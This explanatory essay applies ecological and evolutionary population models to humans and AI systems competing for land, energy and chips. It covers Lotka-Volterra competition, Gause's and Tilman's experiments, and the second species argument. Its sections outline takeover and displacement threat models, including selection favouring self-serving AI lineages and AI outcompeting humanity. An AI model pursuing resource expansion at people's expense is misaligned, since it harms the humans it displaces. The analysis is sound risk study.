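# Models of humans and AI systems as populations competing for resources, and what they imply about human extinction

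## What does it mean to treat humans and AI systems as competing populations?

A population model calculates the future size of a population from its current size and the resources available to it. Ecologists write such models for barnacles on a rock, and economists since Thomas Malthus have written them for people. A small number of researchers now write them for artificial intelligence. They treat humans and AI systems as two populations that use the same land, energy and materials, and ask what happens to people if the AI population grows faster. Depending on the assumptions, humans could become rich while holding a small share of an enormous economy, or they could go extinct.

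A model that treats humans and AI systems as competing populations has five parts: individuals, a way to count them, a rule for how the count grows, a resource in limited supply, and some effect of each population on the other. An early computer simulation called VENUS has all five. According to Farmer and Belin (1990) in *Artificial Life*, Rasmussen and colleagues built VENUS from Core Wars, a game in which programs fight over a computer's memory. The individuals are short programs that multiply by copying themselves, sometimes with a mutation. Each memory location receives "resources" at a steady rate, and a program can run only where it has enough of them. The programs have no goals, but one that spreads through the memory leaves less room for the others.

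Filling in the same parts for humans and AI is harder. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, working at the MIT Sloan School of Management, write the growth of the human population over one generation as

growth = γ + Λ · [f·β₊ − (1 − f)·β₋]

Here γ is the rate at which people would multiply if AI did not exist. Λ measures exposure to AI, which is zero when there is no AI and rises with the number of AI systems per person. The aligned share, f, is the fraction of AI activity that benefits people but reduces the AI's own replication. β₊ is how much this activity raises human growth per unit of exposure, and β₋ is how much the rest lowers it.

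As an invented example, let γ be 0.10, so that the human population would grow by about 10 per cent a generation without AI, and let f be 0.5, β₊ be 0.2 and β₋ be 0.5. At an exposure of 0.2, the human population still grows by about 7 per cent a generation, but at an exposure of 1 it shrinks by about 5 per cent. It shrinks because there are more AI systems, not because they behave any worse.

The AI population multiplies by some factor in each cycle of training and deployment, and the factor drops after a failure that hits many systems at once. Lo and Zhao put a cycle at three months to a year, which gives 25 to 120 AI generations for each human one. At 10 per cent growth a cycle, the AI population would grow about elevenfold in 25 cycles and about 93,000-fold in 120, though some resource would run short long before it reached the larger figure.

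Lo and Zhao's equations contain no stock of land or electricity for humans and AI systems to compete over. The only thing in short supply is human help with recovery after failures. Lo and Zhao assume the harm β₋ and acknowledge that they have not derived it from any model of production, consumption or resource allocation, so their equations don't explain how AI would shrink the human population.

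The human growth rule is also questionable. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, recounts the classic version from Malthus, who argued that the poor can never permanently escape poverty because better conditions mean more surviving children. But Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, points out that couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support. He calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium and doubts that it would last indefinitely. While it does last, human numbers can fall without any competitor, and extra resources need not raise them.

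### What to count

AI systems are harder to count than people. One could count every copy of a model, but a stored copy uses almost no resources, and its owner can make a thousand more without building any chips. Running copies are a better unit because they use power, but they vary enormously in size, and one request can start hundreds of them and end them minutes later. Lo and Zhao mention OpenAI's report that it ran roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on Navier–Stokes, a famous mathematical problem, in September 2026. It is unclear whether the individual in that case is each agent, the whole group, or the company that ran them.

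Lo and Zhao define the AI population as the total number of AI instances. An AI instance is a fixed amount of computing, enough to run one copy of a reference model, so a larger deployed model counts as several instances. Instances that share a design or training recipe, passed on from one generation of systems to the next, form an AI lineage.

Running instances takes chips, power and land, so their number roughly tracks the resources AI uses. Suppose a company replaces ten models with one that needs as much computing as all ten did. Electricity use wouldn't change, and a count of instances would correctly show a steady population, whereas a count of models would show a 90 per cent fall.

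Counting instances is still an imperfect measure. If better chips halve the electricity that each unit of computing needs, the AI population can double without using any more electricity, so instances have to be converted back into energy and land before drawing conclusions about competition. The count also doesn't show whether the instances act separately. Lo and Zhao mostly assume that they do, in which case a mixture of helpful and self-serving behaviour can be the best strategy for growth. When they assume instead that all the instances of a lineage act together, selection pushes the lineage to one extreme or the other.

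The bigger difficulty is that companies own the machines, pay for the power and decide whether to build more. Lo and Zhao list selection through such organisations among the things their model leaves out. Displacement here means a fall in human numbers, or in the resources people can command, because AI systems take those resources. If a cloud company outbids a farmer for a field and builds a data centre on it, the farmer has lost the field to a company. But the company's shareholders are people too, and if the data centre's earnings go to them, humanity as a whole may have lost nothing. A model with a single number for "humans" can't represent a transfer from one person to another. It describes competition between humans and AI well only to the extent that AI systems keep what they take, or spend it on more AI, instead of passing the proceeds back to people.

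### Four different ways to lose

"AI will outcompete us" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement about it arises because people have different meanings in mind. In his 2004 paper, Bostrom distinguishes two senses of "outcompete". In one, the losers run out of resources and die out. In the other, they survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but their share of the population and of the world's wealth keeps falling. He was writing about minds that keep consciousness and leisure competing with more efficient minds that don't, but the distinction applies equally well to people and AI.

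The table below splits things further. Its figures are made up, and total output is deliberately the same in every row after the starting one.

| Outcome | Total output | What people command | Human numbers | Each person, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 8 billion | – |
| Smaller share of a growing total | 10,000 | 200 | 8 billion | twice as much |
| Absolute loss | 10,000 | 50 | 8 billion | half as much |
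| Fall in human numbers | 10,000 | 50 | 4 billion | the same |
| Extinction | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | – |

People with a smaller share of resources haven't been displaced if they command more than before. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that digital minds could far exceed people in number, among other respects. They suggest exploring a bargain that would give such minds 99.99 per cent of society's resources and people 0.01 per cent. On those terms, the economy would have to grow 10,000-fold, a little over thirteen doublings, for people to have as much as before, and they would gain from any further growth.

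People command the same 50 units in the rows for absolute loss and for falling numbers, but they become poorer in the first and fewer in the second. Absolute loss can lead to falling numbers if it pushes many people below what they need to live. The population then shrinks until the remaining resources are enough for those who are left.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. People can recover from a fall in population or living standards, as Europe did after the Black Death. Such a fall becomes an existential catastrophe if it is large and people can't recover from it, for instance because AI systems hold the land and energy they would need.

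The case where humans keep a smaller share is harder to judge. People in that row are twice as rich as before but control only 2 per cent of everything. If that is permanent, and the AI systems use the rest for nothing that anyone has reason to value, then most of what humanity could have achieved is lost, even though nobody has become poorer. That conclusion no longer follows if the AI systems lead good lives of their own or make things that benefit people. Bostrom also questions whether the losers in such a contest could hold out against fitness-maximising competitors in the long run, so people may not keep even their small share.

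He also draws a distinction that the definition does not. He thinks a world in which machines have replaced biological humans would be valueless if the machines were not conscious, because nobody would be there to benefit from the wealth, but not simply because the humans were gone. A reader who agrees will think some human extinctions much worse than others. None of the population models settles this, because they count instances without representing whether those instances are conscious.

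### Competition without a culprit

The best-known argument that AI could end humanity, from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), concerns a single AI rather than a population. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university seminar's outline of the book, sets out the steps. An AI becomes able to control any resource on earth, including people. Its intelligence does little to determine its goals, but almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources, so a plausible default outcome is the end of human civilisation. On this account, the outcome depends almost entirely on that system's goals and whether anyone can stop it.

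A population model doesn't require such a system, or any plan or hostility. Lo and Zhao stress that AI systems need not intend to reproduce. If some kinds of behaviour lead to more copies running, systems that behave in those ways become more common, whether or not the people involved want that. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* (2024) gives the example of a company that voluntarily gives up a cheap but harmful pesticide. It may just lose its business to a company that still uses the pesticide, and nobody ends up better off.

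On the same page, Katja Grace and her co-authors raise the objection that worse competition is not obviously a threat to humanity's existence, and they say they know of no case where the outcome was that bad. They add that AI might also improve matters, for example by making it clearer who is ahead in an arms race, since rivals who know this have less reason to race. I think they are right about competition in general, which is why the details of a model matter. But their examples are firms and armed rivals, which mostly survive losing, while species that lose sometimes go extinct. Much of the disagreement is about which kind of competitor AI would be.

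The two pictures also lead to nearly opposite recommendations. In the takeover story a single dominant power is the danger, but Bostrom's 2004 paper argues that if unregulated evolution is leading to a terrible outcome, the only way to avoid long-term disaster may be a "singleton". This is a world order with one independent decision-making power at the top, which could change what evolution favors.

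### Where the idea came from

Samuel Butler, an English writer living in New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines* in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, on 13 June 1863. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution, he had obtained *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived in the colony, and he signed the letter "Cellarius". Butler called machines a new kingdom of life and asked what would succeed man as the ruler of the earth. He thought that usefulness to people did for machines what natural selection does for animals. He wrote that machines were "gaining ground upon us" and that people would become to them what horses and dogs are to people. Machines would probably treat people well, because they would need people to build and repair them. He then demanded the destruction of every machine. In Butler's letter,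 machines overtake people because people devote more and more of their lives to serving them, not because the two compete for a scarce resource.

In a 1991 book chapter, Farmer and Belin expected a new class of organisms to appear within fifty to a hundred years because making them would be profitable. At first people would redesign the organisms for mutual advantage. Later the organisms might control their own designs, and they might compete with humans once their abilities matched or exceeded human abilities. Farmer and Belin did not see this as simply bad. They wrote that humanity might be the first species to create its own successor, and that the successor might be wiser.

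In 2001, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that his growth model seemed to confirm the intuition that machine intelligence has "Malthusian implications for population and wages", a line quoted by AI Impacts. Bostrom reasoned in the same way in a 2004 paper. Digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly and would need no childhood, so their population might double in days or less, faster than any economy grows. Unless society limits copying, average income falls until the minds can't afford to make more copies. Chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* describes a similar world in which no single agent takes over. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's summary, lists the conditions for it as cheap substitutes for human workers, rapid introduction, little regulation and strong property rights. Wages then fall to about what the substitutes cost, which may be less than a human needs to live,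 and owners of capital receive all the income. If new minds draw resources from a common pool, their numbers grow until resources run short. A rule requiring parents to provide for their own offspring would prevent this.

People don't necessarily die in that world, because starvation wages kill only those with nothing else to live on. *Superintelligence 18*, from the same reading group, describes people doing quite well as long as they own some capital, keep it, and don't multiply too much themselves.

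### Three kinds of model

Researchers who model such ideas draw on three fields. Ecological models start with how fast each population grows alone, how many individuals the environment can support, and how much each member of one population takes from the other. A pair of competition equations then uses these numbers to determine whether the populations coexist or one dies out. These models don't include ownership or payment for resources.

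Economic models take technology, property rights and prices as given. Economists use them to work out what people earn for their work once machines can do it, and who can then afford land and energy. Hanson's growth model is one example. The weak point of these models is that they normally assume somebody will enforce the property rights.

Evolutionary models, including Lo and Zhao's, assume that AI systems vary, that designs pass from one generation to the next, and that some designs spread faster than others. Researchers use these models to work out which behaviour becomes common, and so whether future AI systems will leave people anything, trade with them or help them, whereas ecologists and economists usually assume an answer in advance.

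## When does one competitor eliminate another in ecological models?

Ecologists build their standard model of competition from the growth of a single population. A few animals with plenty to eat multiply at a steady rate. As their numbers rise, each one finds less food, and growth slows until births only just replace deaths. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst described this in 1838 with the logistic equation:

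dN/dt = r · N · (1 − N/K)

N is the number of individuals, and dN/dt is how fast that number changes. r is the growth rate per individual when there is no crowding. K is the carrying capacity, the largest population the environment can sustain when no competitor is present.

In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause explained the bracket as the share of places in the environment that are still vacant. He put five *Paramecium caudatum*, single-celled animals that eat bacteria, into small tubes of food solution and counted them every day. The carrying capacity was 375. On the first day, a tube held about 20 animals, nearly 95 per cent of the places were vacant, and the population grew at close to its full rate. By the fourth day it held 369, less than 2 per cent of the places were vacant, and growth had almost stopped.

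### Two populations in one environment

A competitor takes some of the vacant places. Write H for the number of people and A for the number of AI instances. The Lotka–Volterra competition equations, named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, then give the growth of each population as

dH/dt = r_H · H · (1 − (H + α_H·A)/K_H)

dA/dt = r_A · A · (1 − (A + α_A·H)/K_A)

The growth rates r_H and r_A and the carrying capacities K_H and K_A describe each population on its own. The new symbols, α_H and α_A, are competition coefficients, which measure how much of one population's carrying capacity each member of the other uses up. If α_H is 0.05, twenty AI instances use up as much of the human carrying capacity as one person does. Likewise, α_A is the number of AI instances that would use up as much of the AI carrying capacity as one person does. A coefficient of zero means that the other population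 takes nothing this one needs.

Suppose AI has filled its environment and only a handful of people are left. H is then close to zero and A equals K_A, so the human bracket is positive only if α_H·K_A is less than K_H. This means people can recover only if a full-sized AI population leaves some of their room free. Likewise, a handful of AI instances can grow in a world full of people only if α_A·K_H is less than K_A. Together, these two conditions give four possible outcomes. *Interacting Species*, a university course page from Dynamics of Living Systems, lists them as a win for either side, stable coexistence, and a result that depends on the starting numbers.

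The table works through all four with invented numbers. The carrying capacities are 10 billion people and 100 billion AI instances throughout.

| Room one instance takes (α_H) | Room one person takes (α_A) | Can a few people recover? | Can a few instances recover? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 people | 1 instance | yes | yes | both persist |
| 0.2 people | 1 instance | no | yes | people die out |
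| 0.05 people | 20 instances | yes | no | AI dies out |
| 0.2 people | 20 instances | no | no | depends on who starts ahead |

When both populations persist, setting both brackets to zero gives their final sizes. In billions, H + 0.05·A = 10 and A + H = 100, so there are about 5.3 billion people and 94.7 billion instances. Even with coexistence, the human population is nearly 50% smaller than the 10 billion it could otherwise have reached.

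At 0.2, a full AI population would take up the room of 20 billion people, twice the room available. The AI population can therefore keep growing at levels of crowding that shrink the human population, and it takes the room people leave. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion, the loss of one population because a competitor takes the resource that limits both.

The test depends on α_H and K_A only through their product. If better chips halve α_H but double K_A, the result for people doesn't change. Halving α_H helps people only if the AI population less than doubles.

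### What growth rates decide

AI systems could multiply far faster than people, but that would not by itself determine whether they eliminate us, because neither population's growth rate appears in either test. Each growth rate multiplies a whole bracket, so it affects how quickly a population changes but not the size at which it stops changing.

In the case where people die out, the human population would take roughly 1,100 years to fall from 8 billion to less than one person if its growth rate, r_H, were 2 per cent a year and AI filled the room open to it almost at once. The population would fall by about 3.3 per cent in the first year and by about 2 per cent a year towards the end. Raising r_H to 4 per cent would halve the time to extinction, because r_H multiplies a shortfall of room as well as a surplus. It is hard to believe that a more fertile population would die out sooner, which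 is a reason to distrust the speed of decline these equations predict, even where they are right about its direction.

In the last row of the table, growth rates do affect which population survives. With 3 billion people and 30 billion AI instances at the start, both populations have room to grow. If AI grows much faster, it reaches about 40 billion instances before the number of people has changed much. People then no longer have enough room, and they decline until none are left. If people grow much faster, they reach about 4 billion first and AI dies out instead.

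### Overlap and ability

The American ecologist Peter Chesson reorganised these results in 2000. In the summary by Dynamics of Living Systems, he sorted the causes of coexistence into two classes: niche differences, which favour a species when it is rare, and anything that narrows the gap in competitive ability. For the Lotka–Volterra equations, his condition is the two recovery tests rewritten with two new quantities:

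ρ = √(α_H · α_A)

q = (K_H/K_A) · √(α_A/α_H)

ρ (rho) measures niche overlap, the degree to which the same resources limit both populations. It is 0 if they share nothing that limits them and 1 if they overlap completely. q is the competitive ability of people relative to AI. The two populations coexist if

ρ < q < 1/ρ

In the invented example with α_H at 0.05, the overlap is 0.22 and people's relative ability is 0.45. Both populations persist because 0.45 lies between the limits of 0.22 and 4.5. Raising α_H to 0.2 increases the overlap to 0.45 and lowers people's relative ability to 0.22. This is below the new lower limit of 0.45, so people die out in the model.

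The condition shows how much weaker a competitor can be and still survive. At an overlap of 0.9, it must have at least 90 per cent of the stronger competitor's ability, while at an overlap of 0.01 it can survive with 1 per cent. So we can't predict human extinction just from AI being better at everything, or rule it out just because AI needs different things from us. If AI's competitive ability keeps improving, the overlap has to keep falling for humans to survive. How far people and AI overlap in their use of electricity, land and water has to be measured, because it can't be derived from the equations.

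### Gause's tubes

Gause tested the equations on pairs of *Paramecium* species. To keep the food supply constant, he grew the bacteria they ate separately and put a measured amount into a salt solution in which the bacteria couldn't multiply. He replaced this solution every day after spinning the animals to the bottom of the tube. He started the mixed cultures with 20 animals of each species in five cubic centimetres. Each day he took out a tenth of the liquid, counted the animals in it and destroyed them.

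When Gause put *P. caudatum* and the smaller *P. aurelia* together, both populations grew for the first few days. In the version with the least food, they had taken all of it by the fifth day. *P. caudatum* then dwindled while *P. aurelia* kept increasing. Gause reports that under these conditions one species always displaced the other completely. Mühlbauer, Schulze and colleagues (2020) count his experiments among the earliest and clearest tests of the Lotka–Volterra models. Their software package, *gauseR*, includes 42 datasets for refitting the equations.

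The reason for the result is less clear than textbooks suggest. Growing alone on the same food, *P. aurelia* reached a volume of 105 units and *P. caudatum* reached 64. Gause inferred that one unit of *P. caudatum* eats as much as 1.64 units of *P. aurelia*, and used this figure as the competition coefficient. But 1.64 is 105 divided by 64, which makes the two species exactly tied, so neither can eliminate the other.

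The daily sampling gave *P. aurelia* the advantage. After each removal both species grew back, but *P. aurelia* grew faster, at about 1.12 a day against 0.79, so it also took some of the food *P. caudatum* had been eating. Gause concluded that *P. aurelia* won mainly because of its higher growth rate.

Steady losses are a second exception to the rule that growth rates don't affect the end state, and for people they may be the more important one. If something destroys a fraction m of a population every year, its effective carrying capacity falls from K to K·(1 − m/r), so the same rate of loss does far more damage to a population that recovers slowly. Suppose that, in the invented case where both persist, people grow at 2 per cent a year and AI at 200 per cent, and wars, disasters or breakdowns destroy 1 per cent of both populations every year. The effective human carrying capacity falls by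 half, to 5 billion, while AI's falls by only half a per cent. About 26 million people survive instead of 5.3 billion.

Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, a textbook figure on the same research, shows *P. caudatum* coexisting with a different competitor, *P. bursaria*, in tubes that contained both bacteria and yeast. *P. caudatum* could survive because their diets overlapped less. *P. caudatum* and *P. aurelia* both fed mainly on floating bacteria, whereas *P. bursaria* fed mainly on yeast.

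Small changes in conditions could also reverse a contest. In one oatmeal solution, Gause found that each *Stylonychia*, another single-celled animal, took up the room of 5.5 *Paramecium*, while each *Paramecium* took up the room of only 0.12 *Stylonychia*. In a denser solution with wild bacteria, *Paramecium* strongly affected *Stylonychia*, which had almost no effect on *Paramecium*. In *The influence of biologically conditioned media*, Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934) found that *P. caudatum*, the loser in the first experiment, could multiply faster than *P. aurelia*, but *P. aurelia* resisted waste products better. According to Gause, the bacteria he had used as food in the earlier contest produced waste that held *P. caudatum* back.

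A competition coefficient therefore describes two populations in a particular environment. If researchers measured one for people and AI in 2026, they couldn't expect it to hold after a change in how AI systems are powered.

Gause showed with yeast that one can sometimes calculate a competition coefficient without observing the species compete. Two yeast species poisoned each other with the alcohol they produced. With some oxygen, one produced 1.25 times as much alcohol per unit of volume as the other, and its competition coefficient was also 1.25. Without oxygen, the alcohol ratio was 2.08 but the coefficient was 3.05, and Gause suspected that other waste products contributed to the difference.

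### The population that can live on least

The American ecologist David Tilman went further in the 1970s and 1980s, with a model that predicts the winner from how each population behaves alone. It keeps track of the resource itself. Let R be the amount of the resource left over in the environment. Dynamics of Living Systems gives equations of this type, in which each individual reproduces faster when R is higher, up to some maximum. With b for the maximum birth rate, d for the death rate and k for the resource level at which births reach half their maximum,

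growth per individual = b·R/(k + R) − d

Growth is zero when R equals

R* = k·d/(b − d)

R* (pronounced "R star") is the lowest resource level at which a population can persist. When the resource level, R, is above R*, the population grows and uses more of the resource, which lowers R. The population stops growing when R reaches R*.

If two populations compete for the same resource, the one with the lower R* is still growing when the other has begun to shrink. It reduces R to a level at which the other can't replace its dead. So the population that can persist on the lowest resource level wins, a result called the R* rule.

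In an invented example, people have a maximum birth rate of 0.04 a year, a death rate of 0.02 and a k of 20, which gives them an R* of 20. Each AI instance can produce at most 2 new instances a year, half of all instances shut down each year, and k is 15, so AI's R* is 5. Once AI has brought the resource down to 5, people have 0.008 births a year each against 0.02 deaths, and their numbers fall by 1.2 per cent a year. They decline because the resource is scarcer. AI hasn't attacked them or made them less healthy or fertile at any given level of supply.

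In this model, when species compete for a single resource in steady supply, the one with the lowest R* eliminates the others. Coexistence requires at least two resources. Species with different affinities for one resource usually have different values of R*, so they usually will not coexist, although Dynamics of Living Systems suggests in an exercise that they will.

Tilman's experiments with diatoms, single-celled algae with glassy shells, show that two competitors can coexist when a different resource limits each. Diatoms need both phosphate and silicate. In work he published in 1977, Tilman grew two species, *Asterionella formosa* and *Cyclotella meneghiniana*, separately to find their requirements and then together at different ratios of the two nutrients. *Asterionella* could live on less phosphate and *Cyclotella* on less silicate. *Asterionella* won when phosphate limited both species,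 and *Cyclotella* won when silicate did. At ratios in between, silicate limited *Asterionella* and phosphate limited *Cyclotella*, and the two species coexisted.

Whether one side eliminates the other therefore depends on which resource each runs out of first. People and AI both use electricity, but if a lack of farmland limits people and a lack of chips limits AI, both could persist. People could lose that protection even if their needs didn't change. If chips became cheap enough, AI might next run short of land for solar panels, and land would then limit both populations.

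### Starving or fighting

In *The Principle of Competitive Survival*, the mathematicians Garvey and Fowler (2024) deny that competition for resources eliminates any competitor. They argue that the Lotka–Volterra equations contain no resource. One population simply reduces the other, which they say describes "antagonism, aggression and warfare". In real competition, they write, "the competitors might starve, but they do not fight".

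In Garvey and Fowler's own model, every population follows the logistic equation, but its carrying capacity rises and falls with the remaining resources. With one resource, the carrying capacity is K = g·R, where R is the amount of the resource remaining and g is a constant. All the populations draw on the resource, so each one lowers the others' carrying capacity. Garvey and Fowler prove that the state in which every population survives is always stable, for any number of populations and resources, and they find that any state with a population missing is unstable.

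Their result comes from an assumption about growth that has little to do with accounting for resources, so it does not show that much of the worry about AI outcompeting people is an arithmetic mistake. When a population is very small, N/K is close to zero and its members multiply at almost the full rate r, however little of the resource is left. Ten people with a thousandth of the world's food supply would multiply almost as fast as ten people with all of it. No population in this model needs a minimum amount of the resource to sustain itself, so in Tilman's terms every R* is zero and extinction is impossible by assumption.

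Tilman's model tracks the resource just as explicitly, and one population still eliminates the other without any fighting. Garvey and Fowler cite his work among earlier models with explicit resources, and they acknowledge that some models of this kind reduce to the classical equations if the resource quickly settles to a steady level. The outcome depends mainly on whether a population needs some minimum supply per member to replace its dead, as people clearly do.

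Even the stable coexistence that Garvey and Fowler prove could be disastrous for humans. Suppose a resource would support 10 billion people if untouched, and AI reduces it to a thousandth of its original level. Human carrying capacity would fall to 10 million, but this still counts as coexistence in the model because both populations survive.

A competition coefficient doesn't show how one population harms another. The coefficient for Gause's yeast came mostly from alcohol poisoning. *Evolutionary Dynamics with Fluctuating Population Sizes and Strong Mutualism* (2014) uses a single competition term for both the release of toxins and the use of a shared resource. *A New Lotka-Volterra Model of Competition With Strategic Aggression* (2020) separates direct harm from competition for resources. It derives ordinary competition equations from a shared food supply, then adds a term for attacks,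 with losses on both sides that grow with the number of attackers.

A policy that ensured AI systems never attack people would remove the aggression term but leave the competition for resources unchanged.

### Many competitors in one lake

Competing species often coexist in nature, contrary to the exclusion rule. Hutchinson (1961), in *The Paradox of the Plankton*, asked how so many species of drifting algae can live together in open water. Under the rule, one species should eliminate all the others, because the water is well mixed, the algae need much the same nutrients, and in summer those nutrients are so scarce that competition should be severe.

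Some people suggest that humans might persist among several advanced AI systems the way many species of algae coexist in a lake. Whether this comparison is encouraging depends on why the algae coexist.

Hutchinson's main explanation was that the seasons change which species competes best before any species has won. This works only if a species takes about as long to eliminate its rivals as conditions take to change, which he expected for organisms whose generations last days or weeks. He thought exclusion was more likely among fast-breeding bacteria, because one species can eliminate the others before conditions change, and among long-lived birds and mammals, because they have to cope with the whole range of conditions. People breed slowly and AI systems may multiply very fast, so neither would be in the range where he expected changing conditions to prevent exclusion. Upheaval could easily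 make things worse for people, since AI would recover first after each setback, as *P. aurelia* did after each sampling.

Hutchinson himself saw a problem with this explanation. If conditions keep changing, chance should eliminate some species, yet fossils in the mud of Linsley Pond show that the same diatoms lived together for very long periods. A later thesis, *Co-existence in phytoplankton*, notes that, according to current theory, niche differences still matter in communities that disturbance keeps out of equilibrium.

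He also considered explanations that don't need constant change. A predator may limit one species enough for another to survive. An efficient species may need vitamins that a less efficient one releases, so it can't survive without its competitor. In lakes, many of the algae may live mainly along the shore and on the bottom, and keep recolonising the open water from there.

Each of these could have a counterpart in competition between people and AI, such as a law that limits AI numbers, a service that AI needs and only people can provide, or land that AI can't use. But having several AI systems doesn't by itself produce any of them. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, people lose the total room taken by all the AI populations. Ten AI lineages that together take the room of 20 billion people reduce the room left for people as much as a single lineage that takes the same amount. Several AI lineages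 would be better for people than one only if they held each other's numbers down far enough to leave some room free.

A plankton species can coexist with its competitors even when it is extremely rare. Hutchinson calculated that a species with one individual per litre, a density ordinary methods would barely detect, still has a billion members in the top metre of a lake of one square kilometre. Humanity could also persist as a rare species after being displaced on an enormous scale.

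### Owners, traders and planners

Hutchinson treated competitive exclusion as a mathematical conclusion that follows from its assumptions. If several species coexist where only one should survive, at least one assumption must be false, and the useful work is finding out which. For humans and AI, some of the assumptions are doubtful even before any competition begins.

The equations don't include property rights, so a vacant place goes to whichever population fills it first. If people kept secure ownership of enough land and energy to support 5 billion of them, AI could expand only into the rest, even if it would have eliminated people in a model without property rights. But many people in history have lost land they had a recognised claim to.

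The model also leaves out trade. Both competition coefficients are positive, so every AI instance leaves people with less room. Hutchinson notes that changing a coefficient's sign can represent a helpful relation. If each AI instance in the invented example added room for 0.05 people instead of taking it, perhaps by raising crop yields, the result would be about 14.3 billion people and 85.7 billion instances.

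The sign of one species' effect on another may change over time, though. In the first days of Gause's mixed cultures, *P. caudatum* grew better alongside *P. aurelia* than it did alone, apparently because the number of animals suited the density of bacteria better. Gause had to reverse the sign of *P. aurelia*'s effect on *P. caudatum* for that period. The benefit disappeared as food ran short, and *P. aurelia* then eliminated *P. caudatum*. People could likewise gain from AI while resources are plentiful and lose once they run short, so early benefits are weak evidence about the eventual outcome.

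Companies choose where AI gets its energy, how much land it uses and how many instances to run, whereas *Paramecium* species don't choose what they eat. The coefficients and carrying capacities that the equations treat as fixed therefore depend partly on engineering and political decisions. A government could keep K_A low by limiting the number of chips, or keep α_H low by requiring data centres to use land that nobody can farm. But if AI systems or their owners make those decisions without regard for people, they could just as well adapt AI to use more of what people need.

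Finally, Lotka–Volterra models leave out foresight. People might notice a decline of 2 or 3 per cent a year and act long before it became irreversible. AI systems may be able to plan too. Affili (2021), in *Evolution equations with applications to population dynamics*, studied a contest in which one population chooses how aggressively to attack the other. The attacker can't always win, but from some starting positions it can win by switching between its highest and lowest levels of aggression when no constant level would be enough.

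## Do past displacements support the analogy?

Wild gorillas survive today partly because people have decided to leave them some forest. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the phrase "the gorilla problem" for the question of whether people could keep control in a world with much more intelligent machines. The general version is the second species argument, which AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* breaks into three steps:

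1. Humans dominate other animals, and when both want the same land, humans usually get it. The main reason is that humans have greater cognitive abilities.
2. If another "species" appeared with greater cognitive abilities than ours, people would therefore lose control of the future, and the future would lose most of its value.
3. AI will become that species.

The argument's conclusion is that humans would lose control, which need not mean extinction. Chimpanzees lost control of their future long ago and still exist, though in shrinking numbers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom AI Impacts quotes, calls the argument "very far from airtight logic" but likes it as an intuition.

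The same page lists some doubts about the first step. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't seem to dominate them. In the competition equations, their niches overlap so little that a difference in ability hardly matters. It is also unclear which abilities count, since calculators are better than people at arithmetic but don't dominate them. Humans may also owe their position more to culture, meaning what they pass on through speech, writing and tools, than to individual intelligence. In that case AI would have to outdo whole societies, not just individuals. I don't find this very reassuring, because developers train AI systems on what those societies have written down and can copy whatever one system learns to thousands of others.

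The second step generalises from what happened to other species, so it is only as good as the cases behind it.

### Mammals in South America

In his book *Robot* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec claimed that species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors. His example was the rise of the Isthmus of Panama, which joined North and South America long before humans existed. Northern placental mammals, he wrote, had slightly better metabolisms, reproduction and nervous systems, and eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He thought robots would do the same to people in a completely free market, because competing robot industries would push the price of matter, energy and space beyond what people could pay. However, he expected taxes and other government interference to give people some relief.

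Biologists once gave a similar account. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) quotes Edward O. Wilson's view that northern animals generally prevailed wherever close ecological equivalents met. Later fossil work has undermined the best-known example, the sparassodonts. These relatives of the marsupials were South America's top mammalian predators and included fox-like and sabre-toothed forms.

Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti (2022), in *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators (Metatheria, Sparassodonta)*, used 352 fossils from 66 species to estimate how quickly sparassodont species appeared and died out. Extinctions began to outnumber new species about 17 million years ago, and the group was extinct by about 3 million years ago. The first northern carnivores, raccoon relatives with a mixed diet, arrived about 7 million years ago without any rise in the sparassodonts'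 extinction rate. Cats, dogs and weasels would have been closer rivals, but they reached South America only after the sparassodonts had died out. Tarquini and colleagues link the decline to the loss of prey, a cooling climate and the rise of the Andes, which made much of the continent drier.

*No evidence for niche competition* (Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile, 2024) tested whether the sabre-tooths of North and South America competed by comparing the climates they lived in. The southern *Thylacosmilus* shared a fair range of climates with one northern species, but their fossils come from different regions. Its climates overlapped little with those of the other northern species, which did spread through South America. The main comparison used only 28 fossil records, so it would be weak evidence without the dates from the larger study.

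South America's native mammals did fare badly overall. Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues (2020) analysed nearly 20,000 fossil records in *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals drove the asymmetry*. The number of native genera (groups of closely related species) fell by 52 per cent in South America between the late Miocene and the Pliocene, compared with 25 per cent in North America. Mammals crossed in both directions at similar rates, and the immigrants did about equally well on both continents, but South America's natives died out faster than North America's.

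Carrillo and colleagues suggest that a colder, drier climate and perhaps a meteorite impact contributed. For the native hoofed animals, they think predation is more plausible than competition, because those animals, unlike the deer and other hoofed animals arriving from the north, had not evolved alongside placental carnivores. Most of the fossils come from the temperate south, so evidence from the tropics could still change these conclusions. But the displacement took millions of years, not the few thousand Moravec gives, and the northern predators he considers superior mostly arrived after the native ones had gone. His prediction about robots and prices is an economic argument and has to be judged without this example.

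### Neanderthals

Neanderthals are a closer parallel, because their brains were about as large as ours. According to *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (Stanford News, 2016), modern humans reached Europe about 45,000 years ago, and the Neanderthals disappeared within about 5,000 years.

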